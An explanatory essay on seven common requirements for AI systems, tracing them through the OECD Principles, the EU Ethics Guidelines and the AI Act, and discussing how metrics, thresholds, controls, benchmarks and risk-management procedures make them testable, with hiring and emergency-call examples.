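# Seven requirements for AI systems (safe, rights-respecting, transparent, traceable, non-discriminatory, responsible, environmentally sustainable) and how to make them testable

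## Where the seven requirements come from

Since 2019, governments and international organisations have published lists of properties that artificial intelligence (AI) systems should have. The lists vary in length and wording, but seven properties recur. An AI system should be safe and respect people's rights. People should be able to learn that they are dealing with AI and how it reaches its results. The system should keep records that allow someone to reconstruct what happened. It should not discriminate, a person or organisation should be responsible for it, and its environmental impact should be sustainable.

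Most of these lists are recommendations that no court can enforce. The main exceptions are the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is the European Union's general law on AI, and a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the ethics guidelines that regulators elsewhere mostly preferred, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU's binding rules cover less of the list than political statements about the law suggest.

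No official document contains exactly these seven terms, but five of them come from one sentence in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. In May 2023, when two of its committees voted on the draft Act, Parliament announced that its members wanted AI systems to be overseen by people and to be "safe, transparent, traceable, non-discriminatory, and environmentally friendly". Responsibility and respect for rights come from two documents that are four years older, the OECD Principles and the EU's Ethics Guidelines.

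### The OECD Principles

The OECD is an organisation of 38 countries, most of them high-income democracies. On 22 May 2019 its Council adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the OECD calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society had done the preparatory work in four meetings. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from the Recommendation.

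The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone involved with AI, followed by five policy recommendations for governments. The principles are:

- **1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequalities and protecting natural environments.
- **1.2 Rule of law, human rights and democratic values.** This covers fairness, non-discrimination, dignity, autonomy, privacy, data protection and labour rights. It also calls for safeguards such as human oversight, including against misuse.
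- **1.3 Transparency and explainability.** People should know when they are interacting with AI. Where feasible, they should get plain information about the data and logic behind a result, and those whom a result harms should get enough information to challenge it.
- **1.4 Robustness, security and safety.** A system should work properly in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions, without "unreasonable" risks. People should be able to override, repair or retire one that behaves badly.
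- **1.5 Accountability.** Those who build and run AI should answer for its proper functioning and for the other four principles, keep datasets and decisions traceable, and manage risks at every phase of a system's life.

None of the five principles contains a number or a pass mark. The second, third and fifth share the qualifier that measures should suit the context and match the state of the art, and the fourth recommends safety mechanisms only "as appropriate". An OECD recommendation creates no legal duty. Countries that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the others expect them to do their best to carry it out.

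The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, and the negotiators of the AI Act then brought their definition closer to the OECD's. In May 2024 the OECD added passages on misinformation and on the human override, made environmental sustainability explicit, and moved traceability under accountability.

### The Ethics Guidelines and their seven requirements

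In April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its AI principles, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, independent experts appointed by the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Euronews' *EU issues ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019) noted that the guidelines were not legally binding and asked whether they would be enough.

The experts started from a general definition of trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) treats these three conditions as a baseline that every system must meet. The ethical condition rests on four principles, which *Towards a responsible innovation* lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand what a system does and why).

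The experts derived seven requirements from these four principles. Respect for autonomy yields *human agency and oversight*, which means that people must be able to control the system and that it must serve them. Prevention of harm yields *technical robustness and safety*, which includes resistance to attack, and *privacy and data governance*. Explicability yields *transparency*, which includes traceability instead of leaving it as a separate requirement. Fairness yields *diversity, non-discrimination and fairness* and *accountability*. The last requirement, *societal and environmental well-being*, draws on both fairness and prevention of harm. The Guidelines' seven requirements are therefore very similar but not identical to the seven properties listed at the start. In 2020 the group turned its requirements into the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a set of checklists for voluntary self-assessment.

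*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) took the seven principles that came up most often in a meta-analysis of the literature and found that they corresponded to the Guidelines' seven requirements. That is some evidence of consensus on these requirements, but I would not give it much weight, because the Guidelines were among the first formal documents in the field and later writers probably borrowed from them.

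Two United Nations texts, neither of them legally binding, support similar requirements. In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Its ten principles cover all seven properties and add others, such as proportionality and public awareness. The United States proposed a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024.

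### Roles and risk levels in the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A *deployer* uses an AI system in a professional capacity. A company that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer who uses it is a deployer. The provider also states the system's *intended purpose*, the use it is meant for, and which rules apply depends largely on that statement.

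The European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels of risk:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.
- **High risk.** These systems carry the fullest duties. Examples are software that scores exams, screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery.
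- **Limited risk.** Here the duties concern disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine or marking synthetic images.
- **Minimal or no risk.** Most AI systems fall here, and the Act leaves them almost entirely alone.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) and Annex I cover a system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Article 6(2) and Annex III cover a system whose use appears on a list that includes hiring, education and credit. A provider may exempt a listed system from the high-risk duties by concluding that it poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

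General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, have their own chapter in the Act because they can do many things and so cannot be judged by a single use. Their providers must produce technical documentation and a summary of training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", have further duties, such as evaluating the models and reporting incidents. The negotiators set the initial threshold for these models at 10^25 floating-point operations of training computation, above what Parliament had wanted and below the 10^26 in the Council's mandate.

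### How the general principles ended up in a recital

Parliament wanted the ethical principles to apply to every AI system, whatever its risk. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Amendment 213, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, would have inserted an Article 4a with "general principles applicable to all AI systems". The article would have required everyone subject to the law to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, each with a short definition. The six were all the requirements of the Ethics Guidelines except accountability.

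The proposed article was weaker than its heading suggested. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have satisfied the principles by meeting the ordinary high-risk duties. Other systems would have satisfied them through existing provisions, technical standards and codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". The maker of a low-risk chatbot would have had to make its best efforts to follow the principles, but an inspector could have checked little of this. The article's third paragraph was stronger. It would have required the Commission to include the principles in its requests for technical standards, and the standards bodies to treat them, including environmental well-being, as objectives when writing standards for high-risk systems.

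The governments of the member states, which negotiate through the Council, wanted a narrower law. After the two sides reached a deal in December 2023, the Council's presidency explained it in a note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2024). Article 1 of the compromise mentions democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, but every later reference to risk covers only health, safety and fundamental rights, as the Council had asked. None of the note's fourteen points explains why Article 4a disappeared. I suspect it was dropped because a general duty to pursue environmental and social well-being fits badly in a law about those three kinds of risk.

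The definitions remain almost word for word in recital 27 of the final Act, which the Council of the European Union published before signature. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but nobody can be fined for breaching one. The recital changes Article 4a's "shall be developed" to "are developed" and attributes the definitions to the expert group. It names seven principles but defines only six. Accountability is back in the list without a definition, most likely because the drafters carried over the six definitions from Parliament's text. The paragraph on standards is also reduced, and the recital only encourages standards bodies to take the principles into account.

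The articles themselves give the principles some support. *Article 95*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to facilitate codes of conduct with clear objectives and "key performance indicators". These codes may draw on the Ethics Guidelines and may cover environmental impact, but companies don't have to follow them. The current Article 4a is unrelated to the principles, because legislators reused the number in 2026 for a provision that permits processing sensitive personal data to look for bias.

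The table sets the seven properties against the three documents, with article numbers from the Act as amended in 2026.

| Property | OECD Principles | Ethics Guidelines | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act: other systems and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.4 (voluntary) | Technical robustness and safety (voluntary) | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (binding) | Codes under Article 95 (voluntary); extra duties for models with systemic risk, Article 55 (binding) |
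| Rights-respecting | 1.2 (voluntary) | Human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance (voluntary) | Article 14: human oversight; Article 27: impact assessment by some deployers (binding) | Bans in Article 5 (binding); otherwise Article 95 (voluntary) |
| Transparent | 1.3 (voluntary) | Transparency (voluntary) | Article 13: information for deployers (binding) | Article 50: disclosure of chatbots and synthetic content (binding) |
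| Traceable | 1.5 (voluntary) | Part of transparency (voluntary) | Articles 12 and 19: automatic logs (binding) | Article 95 (voluntary) |
| Non-discriminatory | 1.2 (voluntary) | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness (voluntary) | Article 10: examination of data for bias (binding) | Article 95 (voluntary); Article 4a permits bias checks but requires none |
| Responsible | 1.5 (voluntary) | Accountability (voluntary) | Articles 16, 17 and 26: duties of providers and deployers (binding) | Article 4: support for staff AI literacy (binding); otherwise Article 95 (voluntary) |
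| Environmentally sustainable | 1.1 (voluntary) | Societal and environmental well-being (voluntary) | Limit on impact (absent); Article 95 (voluntary) | Limit on impact (absent); Article 53: energy use in model documentation (binding) |

Most of the binding duties in the table apply to high-risk systems. Six of the seven properties bring at least one duty for these systems, but sustainability brings none. SDIA's *Article 1*, a commentary from an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the environmental obligations on AI companies "meager".

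### The dates, and the amendment of 2026

"Binding" also needs a date. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
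| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

As of December 2026, the duties in the high-risk column are law but do not yet apply. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products, but the EU postponed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It cited late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

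Sources disagree about when that law was adopted. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, which its research service updated in October 2026, lists adoption by the Council and Parliament on 29 May 2026. That date cannot be right, because according to the official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

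Article 111 extends the effect of the postponement beyond the new dates. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Providers of other systems have an incentive to launch before the relevant date and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

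The Omnibus also softened one of the few duties that apply at every level of risk. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge and need not guarantee any particular level of it. The legislators argued that the stricter duty burdened smaller firms and maintain that the amendments as a whole do not lower the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

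### Who disputes the list

Some critics think lists of principles are too convenient for the companies that sign them. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) notes that the wave of guidelines before the AI Act drew accusations of "ethics washing", the use of ethical commitments to look responsible and avoid regulation. These critics have a point, since most of the entries in the table are voluntary. But their objection concerns the lack of enforcement and doesn't count against the properties themselves.

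There is also a more philosophical doubt about the word "trustworthy". *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) observes that the Guidelines assume an AI system is the kind of thing people can trust, which is not obvious. Someone can rely on a bridge and still think that only its engineers deserve trust. I think this matters little for testing, because an inspector can examine a system's error rate or logs without deciding whether anyone ought to trust it.

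The United States has challenged the content of these requirements. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI overlap heavily with the European and OECD lists, covering safety, security, transparency, accountability, privacy and fairness. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, asked NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In May 2024 the OECD, whose members include the United States, had adopted a text that names misinformation, diversity and environmental sustainability as proper concerns of AI policy.

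The American objection is about diversity, the environment, and how far governments should concern themselves with false information. Safety is not in dispute, since the same plan calls for more research on the robustness and interpretability of AI and for the government to evaluate security risks from the most capable models.

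## How a principle becomes something that can be tested

Governments can agree that an AI system should be safe without agreeing on how to check this. Making the principle testable takes several steps. Legislators turn it into a legal duty, and lawyers and engineers break the duty into sub-requirements narrow enough to examine one at a time. For each one, someone chooses a *metric*, a defined quantity such as an error rate, or a *control*, a check that a process, document or safeguard exists and that people follow it. A metric also needs a *threshold*, the value that separates a pass from a failure. Someone must then gather the evidence, and someone with the authority to judge it must do so.

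### An AI system that ranks job applicants

Suppose a provider sells software that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs, so that recruiters read only the applications near the top. Since hiring is a high-risk use, a new system of this kind must meet the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 December 2027. In the 2024 wording quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024), Article 15(1) requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and Article 13(3)(b) requires the provider to state that level and its metrics in the instructions for use. The table follows the accuracy duty through every step, with hypothetical figures.

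| Step | In the example | Technical matter or value choice |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Technical robustness and safety | Value choice by legislators |
| Legal duty | Accuracy appropriate to the intended purpose | Value choice by legislators |
| Sub-requirement | People who would do the job well appear near the top | Value choice: what counts as doing the job well |
| Metric | Share of all suitable applicants who are in the top 60 | Technical to calculate; value choice about which errors matter |
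| Threshold | At least 70% | Value choice, informed by measurements |
| Evidence | Test results and records of how the provider got them | Mostly technical |
| Verdict | The provider concludes that the system complies | Legal judgement |

The hardest choice is in the sub-requirement, where the provider has to pick an observable substitute for whether an applicant would do the job well, because nobody can observe that in advance. Recruiters' past decisions are easy to collect, but a system that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces the recruiters' mistakes. Supervisors' ratings after a year are closer to the job itself, but they exist only for the people the employer hired. The provider could also pay trained assessors to judge old applications without seeing the system's ranking. A system could look accurate by one of these standards and poor by another, and the provider cannot determine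 by calculation which standard is right.

Suppose the provider uses assessors, who find 40 suitable people among 200 applicants. The system's top 20 contains 15 of them and its top 60 contains 32. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 wastes little time, since 75% of those applicants are suitable, but misses 25 suitable people. A recruiter who reads the top 60 finds 80% of the suitable people, but nearly half of the reading is wasted. Choosing a metric is harder than calculating one, because wasted reading takes up the employer's time, while suitable applicants who are missed lose a chance at the job.

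The Act gives no number for the threshold. A provider might set one by asking experienced recruiters to rank the same 200 applications. If their top 60 contained 70% of the suitable people, 70% would be a defensible minimum, though a system that only just met it would miss three suitable applicants in ten. Someone could reasonably object that software used by hundreds of employers should do better than a single recruiter, because it repeats its mistakes about the same applicant from one employer to the next.

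Sampling error is a technical matter. If the 40 suitable applicants are a random sample of those the system will encounter, finding 32 of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 65% and 90%. The system has scored above the threshold, but the provider has not shown that its true rate is above 70%. The same 80% score on 400 suitable applicants would narrow the range to about 76–84%, which is enough. (Showing that a rare failure is rare takes far larger samples, and an acceptable average can hide a much worse rate for women or older applicants, which is what fairness metrics are for.)

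The evidence should identify the software version, describe the applications and include the instructions the assessors followed. It should also show that the provider fixed the threshold before seeing the results. Otherwise, a provider whose system scores 64% could set the threshold at 60% afterwards to make the system pass.

For a hiring system, the provider judges this evidence itself, under a procedure called internal control, and a public authority can review the conclusion later. The provider and the authority may well disagree. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*, asked six people with legal training to assess 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, some of them for hiring. Three people read each excerpt and scored, from 1 to 5, how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's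 alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.651. They disagreed most about Article 10, on data, and Article 15, which contains the accuracy duty. One credit-scoring excerpt received scores of 1, 5 and 5.

Much of the disagreement came from one strict reader and one lenient reader, and without them alpha rises to 0.786. Some of the readers were still law students, and a language model had written the excerpts, so professional assessors with a complete file might agree more. Language models can also assess the excerpts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the readers' median score on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, but o3 mini was more lenient than the median on 54% of them. Matching the median makes verdicts more uniform, but it is weak evidence that they are correct when the readers themselves disagree.

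### Controls and tests

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, mapped the high-risk duties as a whole in a similar way. They started with the seven requirements of the Ethics Guidelines and added four that are central to the Act's conformity assessments: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divided these eleven requirements into 48 sub-requirements and attached 66 methods of checking them from sources such as international standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and research papers.

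Each method is either a control or a *test*, which measures how a system behaves under stated conditions. Each has one or more targets: the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. For example, checking that a dataset has a description of its origins is a control aimed at data and processes. Checking whether a model's confidence matches its performance is a test aimed at the model.

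The mapping's tables contain 53 controls and 13 tests. The last two columns below cover the paper's case study, an AI system that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles.

| Requirement | Controls in mapping | Tests in mapping | Controls at Scania | Tests at Scania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
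| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Transparency | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
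| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **53** | **13** | **36** | **7** |

(One of the seven Scania tests combines two techniques for explaining a model's output. Counting them separately gives eight.)

Even 13 is a generous count, because two of the tests look more like controls by the paper's own definitions. The "test" for resistance to attack is to check whether someone has done adversarial testing, and one of the fairness tests is to check whether someone has examined the data for gaps.

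Some requirements don't need tests. An auditor can read in a document whether a company has assigned responsibility for each stage of development. Human oversight does need testing. The mapping's controls cover whether an operator can supervise the system and override it, and a recruiter who has an override button but never presses it would meet them. An assessor could therefore also plant errors in the applicant rankings and count how many the recruiters notice.

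At Scania, the team ran the detector under heavy simulated traffic and attacked it with synthetic intrusions. For the fairness test, they balanced the types of attack in the data, which is reasonable engineering but has nothing to do with discrimination against people. The case study omits the mapping's environmental test, which is to track energy use. It lists detection rate and response time among the evidence to provide, but gives no values or pass marks for them, and many of its entries describe work still to be done. The project is ongoing, so this may change. So far, the case study is good evidence that the mapping can organise a compliance file, but it doesn't show whether the detector would pass.

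The mapping is still more specific than the EU expert group's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) of 2020. ALTAI is for self-assessment, while outside auditors could also use the mapping's methods. Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms (Position Paper)*, observe that ALTAI's glossary leaves room for interpretation and that such assessment tools remain high-level. With the mapping, an auditor can at least name the missing document or measurement. But the provider of the applicant-ranking software would learn from it only that they should collect evidence of performance and check calibration. The provider would still choose the metric and the threshold, and Buscemi and colleagues say they did not intend the mapping to be prescriptive.

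It makes sense to rely on controls because the same control can apply to a vehicle and a hiring tool, whereas a useful test has to fit the system. Controls also make tests more credible, since a good score on data of unknown origin is weak evidence. But a provider could pass every control, as long as it documented its software's performance properly, even if the software ranked job applicants almost at random.

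The supply of ready-made tools also affects what providers measure. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 938 tools in the OECD's catalogue as of July 2025. Most of the effort had gone into transparency, fairness and robustness, and few tools covered explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The analysis relied on the OECD's own labels, and the number of tools doesn't show how well they work. Still, the imbalance suggests that providers will find it easier to produce evidence about bias than about energy use.

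### COMPL-AI, an early attempt with benchmarks

COMPL-AI, a 2024 project by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, relied much more on tests. It translated the AI Act's requirements into benchmarks for large language models, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Of the 12 models tested, the smaller ones generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all struggled with diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The public leaderboard, LatticeFlow's *compl-ai-board*, gained results for Google's Gemini later in autumn 2024. All of these models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

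The translation itself has held up better, especially in showing which requirements are hard to test. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that human oversight imposes no technical requirement on a model in isolation. They found no adequate way to measure explainability or corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome). They benchmarked copyright and privacy, but INSAIT described both as still difficult to benchmark.

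In other cases, COMPL-AI measured only a related property. The Act requires that deployers be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, and COMPL-AI tested this with calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Good calibration can help a recruiter judge how far to trust a ranking, but even a perfectly calibrated model may not show why it put one applicant above another. COMPL-AI's developers acknowledged that their metrics missed parts of interpretability.

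Accuracy raised a similar problem. To cover the duty to report accuracy, COMPL-AI ran general benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and coding. If the applicant-ranking software is built on a language model, a high coding score is almost no evidence that it finds good call-centre staff. The developers made the project feasible by testing models without the systems around them, but the Act requires a high-risk system to be judged against its intended purpose.

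### Whether a metric measures the property it names

In the social sciences, *construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the idea to the study of fairness in computing. It distinguishes a *construct*, such as need for medical care, from its *operationalisation*, the observable quantity that stands in for it. Many American healthcare models used the cost of care as a stand-in for need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

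Jacobs and Wallach first ask whether a measurement is *reliable*, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness and 96 the next year, which is hard to believe of a real change in teaching. Validity is a matter of degree and has several aspects. For the applicant-ranking software, they lead to questions such as these:

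- Does the measure of suitability cover everything that matters in the job, including patience with angry callers?
- Does it agree with other, already validated measures of suitability?
- Does it track something else, such as fluent writing or an expensive education?
- Does it predict things that played no part in building it, such as customer complaints a year later?
- What happens to applicants and employers when people start using it?

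Jacobs and Wallach also separate disputes about measurement from disputes about values. If two people agree that a good employee resolves callers' problems, they can investigate whether the assessors' scores predict that. But if one of them instead thinks a good employee is whoever sells the most, no study of the scores will settle the argument. Jacobs and Wallach want people to conduct value disputes openly, because expressing them mathematically makes them less accessible to the people the system affects.

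Most benchmarks for language models have weaknesses of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and benchmarks for alignment often targeted contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers' judgements were only moderately consistent (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 on 46 papers that they reviewed twice), so the exact percentages are uncertain, although the lack of statistical testing is too widespread for this to affect that finding much.

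In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, discarded eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If two benchmarks measure the same property, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. For safety properties such as bias or refusing harmful requests, the correlations between benchmarks were often weak and sometimes negative. That could mean some benchmarks are bad, or that "bias" covers several different things. Either explanation is a problem for someone who needs to certify a system as unbiased, because the result may depend on which benchmark the provider picks.

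They also examined BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new commercial models. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Across models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A company could therefore improve its bias score by making its model better at reasoning.

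Benchmarks for over-refusal, the tendency to reject harmless requests, did better. They measured something clearly distinct from both refusal and general capability. Their designers set out to measure one specific failure that existing benchmarks missed. Narrow properties are probably easier to measure well, which is a reason to break a legal duty into small parts before choosing metrics.

### Mittelstadt's argument and the law

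*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019), published before the AI Act, argued that agreement on principles should not reassure anyone. The principles of AI ethics closely resemble those of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt attributed their influence in medicine to the institutions around them. He argued that AI development lacked a common aim, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. Shared principles were therefore unlikely to have a similar effect in AI, and could hide deep disagreement about what they required.

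Binding law best addresses the premise about accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose a licence, whereas a company that broke its own AI principles in 2019 risked little beyond embarrassment. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that merely having an ethics code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, and that codes worked only when organisations embedded and enforced them. The AI Act adds duties, supervisory authorities and fines, but these will not apply to hiring systems until December 2027.

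The Act only partly answers the premise about common aims. Doctors have a *fiduciary duty*, which means that they must put their patients' interests first, while companies owe theirs to shareholders. The provider of the ranking software sells to the employer, and the applicants are not party to the deal. The Act obliges the provider to protect applicants' rights but does not make it their fiduciary. Such a duty may be less necessary where harm is easy to see. Toaster manufacturers have no fiduciary duty to users, but product-safety law still works tolerably well, and people notice a burnt hand. A rejected applicant, however, rarely finds out that the ranking was wrong, and Mittelstadt points out that developers may never see the effects of design decisions either.

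The law does little to establish professional norms for AI developers. Medicine has revised its codes over centuries, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared account of what a good developer does. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, but the Act regulates companies and products instead, and the 2026 amendment weakened its requirement on staff knowledge of AI.

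The premise about methods has two parts, which the law affects differently. The first is that developers lacked proven ways to translate principles into requirements. The Act makes this translation compulsory for high-risk systems but leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards (European technical standards that support the law), which are late. *From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026) reports, from interviews with ten experts and a survey of 15 practitioners, that organisations often had no structured way to turn the Act's duties into testable requirements and evidence. This is suggestive at best, because the participants were few and recruited largely through the researchers' own networks and channels. The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues is a serious candidate for such a method, but one unfinished case study is not enough to prove it. The second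 part concerns methods for checking a translation. These are better established, since social scientists have assessed construct validity for decades, and the main problem is that benchmark developers don't use them enough.

The other part is philosophical, and no law or standard can remove it. Mittelstadt argues that people make new value judgements at each stage of translation, so agreement on a principle does not justify the requirements derived from it. Two providers can both accept that a hiring system should be accurate, yet one can measure accuracy by agreement with past recruiters and the other by performance on the job. A standard could make them use the same metric and threshold, but the people who wrote it would then have made the value judgement for the providers, and they would still owe applicants a reason for it.

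## Safety and acceptable risk

Safety engineers usually define safety as the absence of unacceptable risk. By that definition, a safe product, such as a ladder, can still hurt people. The AI Act follows the same tradition. Article 3 of the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Tests can help estimate it, but someone still has to decide how much of it other people should bear.

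Accuracy, robustness and security are distinct properties that all contribute to safety. For software that sorts emergency calls by urgency, a high-risk use under the Act, accuracy is how often it picks the right category. The software is robust if it stays accurate when the line is bad or the caller is panicking, and secure if it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail, such as flooding it with synthetic calls.

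Suppose that software sorts emergency calls, and 20 in every 1,000 are life-threatening. One version of the software is right 98% of the time, but its 20 errors are the 20 life-threatening calls, which it marks as routine. Another version is right only 90% of the time, but all 100 of its errors send an ambulance to someone who didn't need one. The second version is less accurate but much safer, as long as there are enough ambulances to cover the unnecessary trips.

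### "Unreasonable", "acceptable" and "appropriate"

The OECD Principles call for AI systems that pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks, but don't define the word. Article 9 of the AI Act is stricter. The residual risk from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the overall residual risk, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Providers must also eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, even when those risks are already acceptable.

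Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or technical information. Under a literal reading, the risk-management duty excludes serious risks that nobody knows how to reduce, even though such risks should make a provider hesitate to sell the system.

Article 15 applies a different standard to performance. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must each reach an "appropriate" level, and systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. These levels describe the system, whereas residual risk depends on what happens to people when the system fails. The provider of the call-sorting software could truthfully declare 98% accuracy in the instructions for use even if the product's residual risk were unacceptable.

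Article 9(8) of the Act requires the provider to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing the system against them, but gives no values for them. Article 9 also does not say who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. In the first instance the provider does, since it runs the risk-management system.

### The risk-management cycle

The most detailed guide to Article 9 is a draft European standard, prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026, and it may still change. It draws heavily on product safety. Applied to the call-sorting software, its cycle runs roughly as follows.

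1. The provider's management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The provider then writes criteria for individual risks and for the overall residual risk, along with a plan and a file for the records.
2. Starting from the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, the provider identifies hazards and traces how each could lead to harm. Here the hazard is a wrong "routine" label, the hazardous situation is a person in cardiac arrest waiting in a queue, and the harm is death or brain damage. The provider estimates how probable and how severe that harm is.
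3. The provider compares each estimate with the criteria.
4. It tests the system under a written plan, possibly in real-world conditions.
5. It reduces the risks in a fixed order of preference. Under Article 9, design comes first, such as passing every call that mentions someone not breathing straight to a person. Protective measures come next, such as having dispatchers recheck calls marked as routine, followed by information and training. The provider verifies that these measures work and evaluates what risk is left.
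6. It judges the overall residual risk and reviews the whole process.
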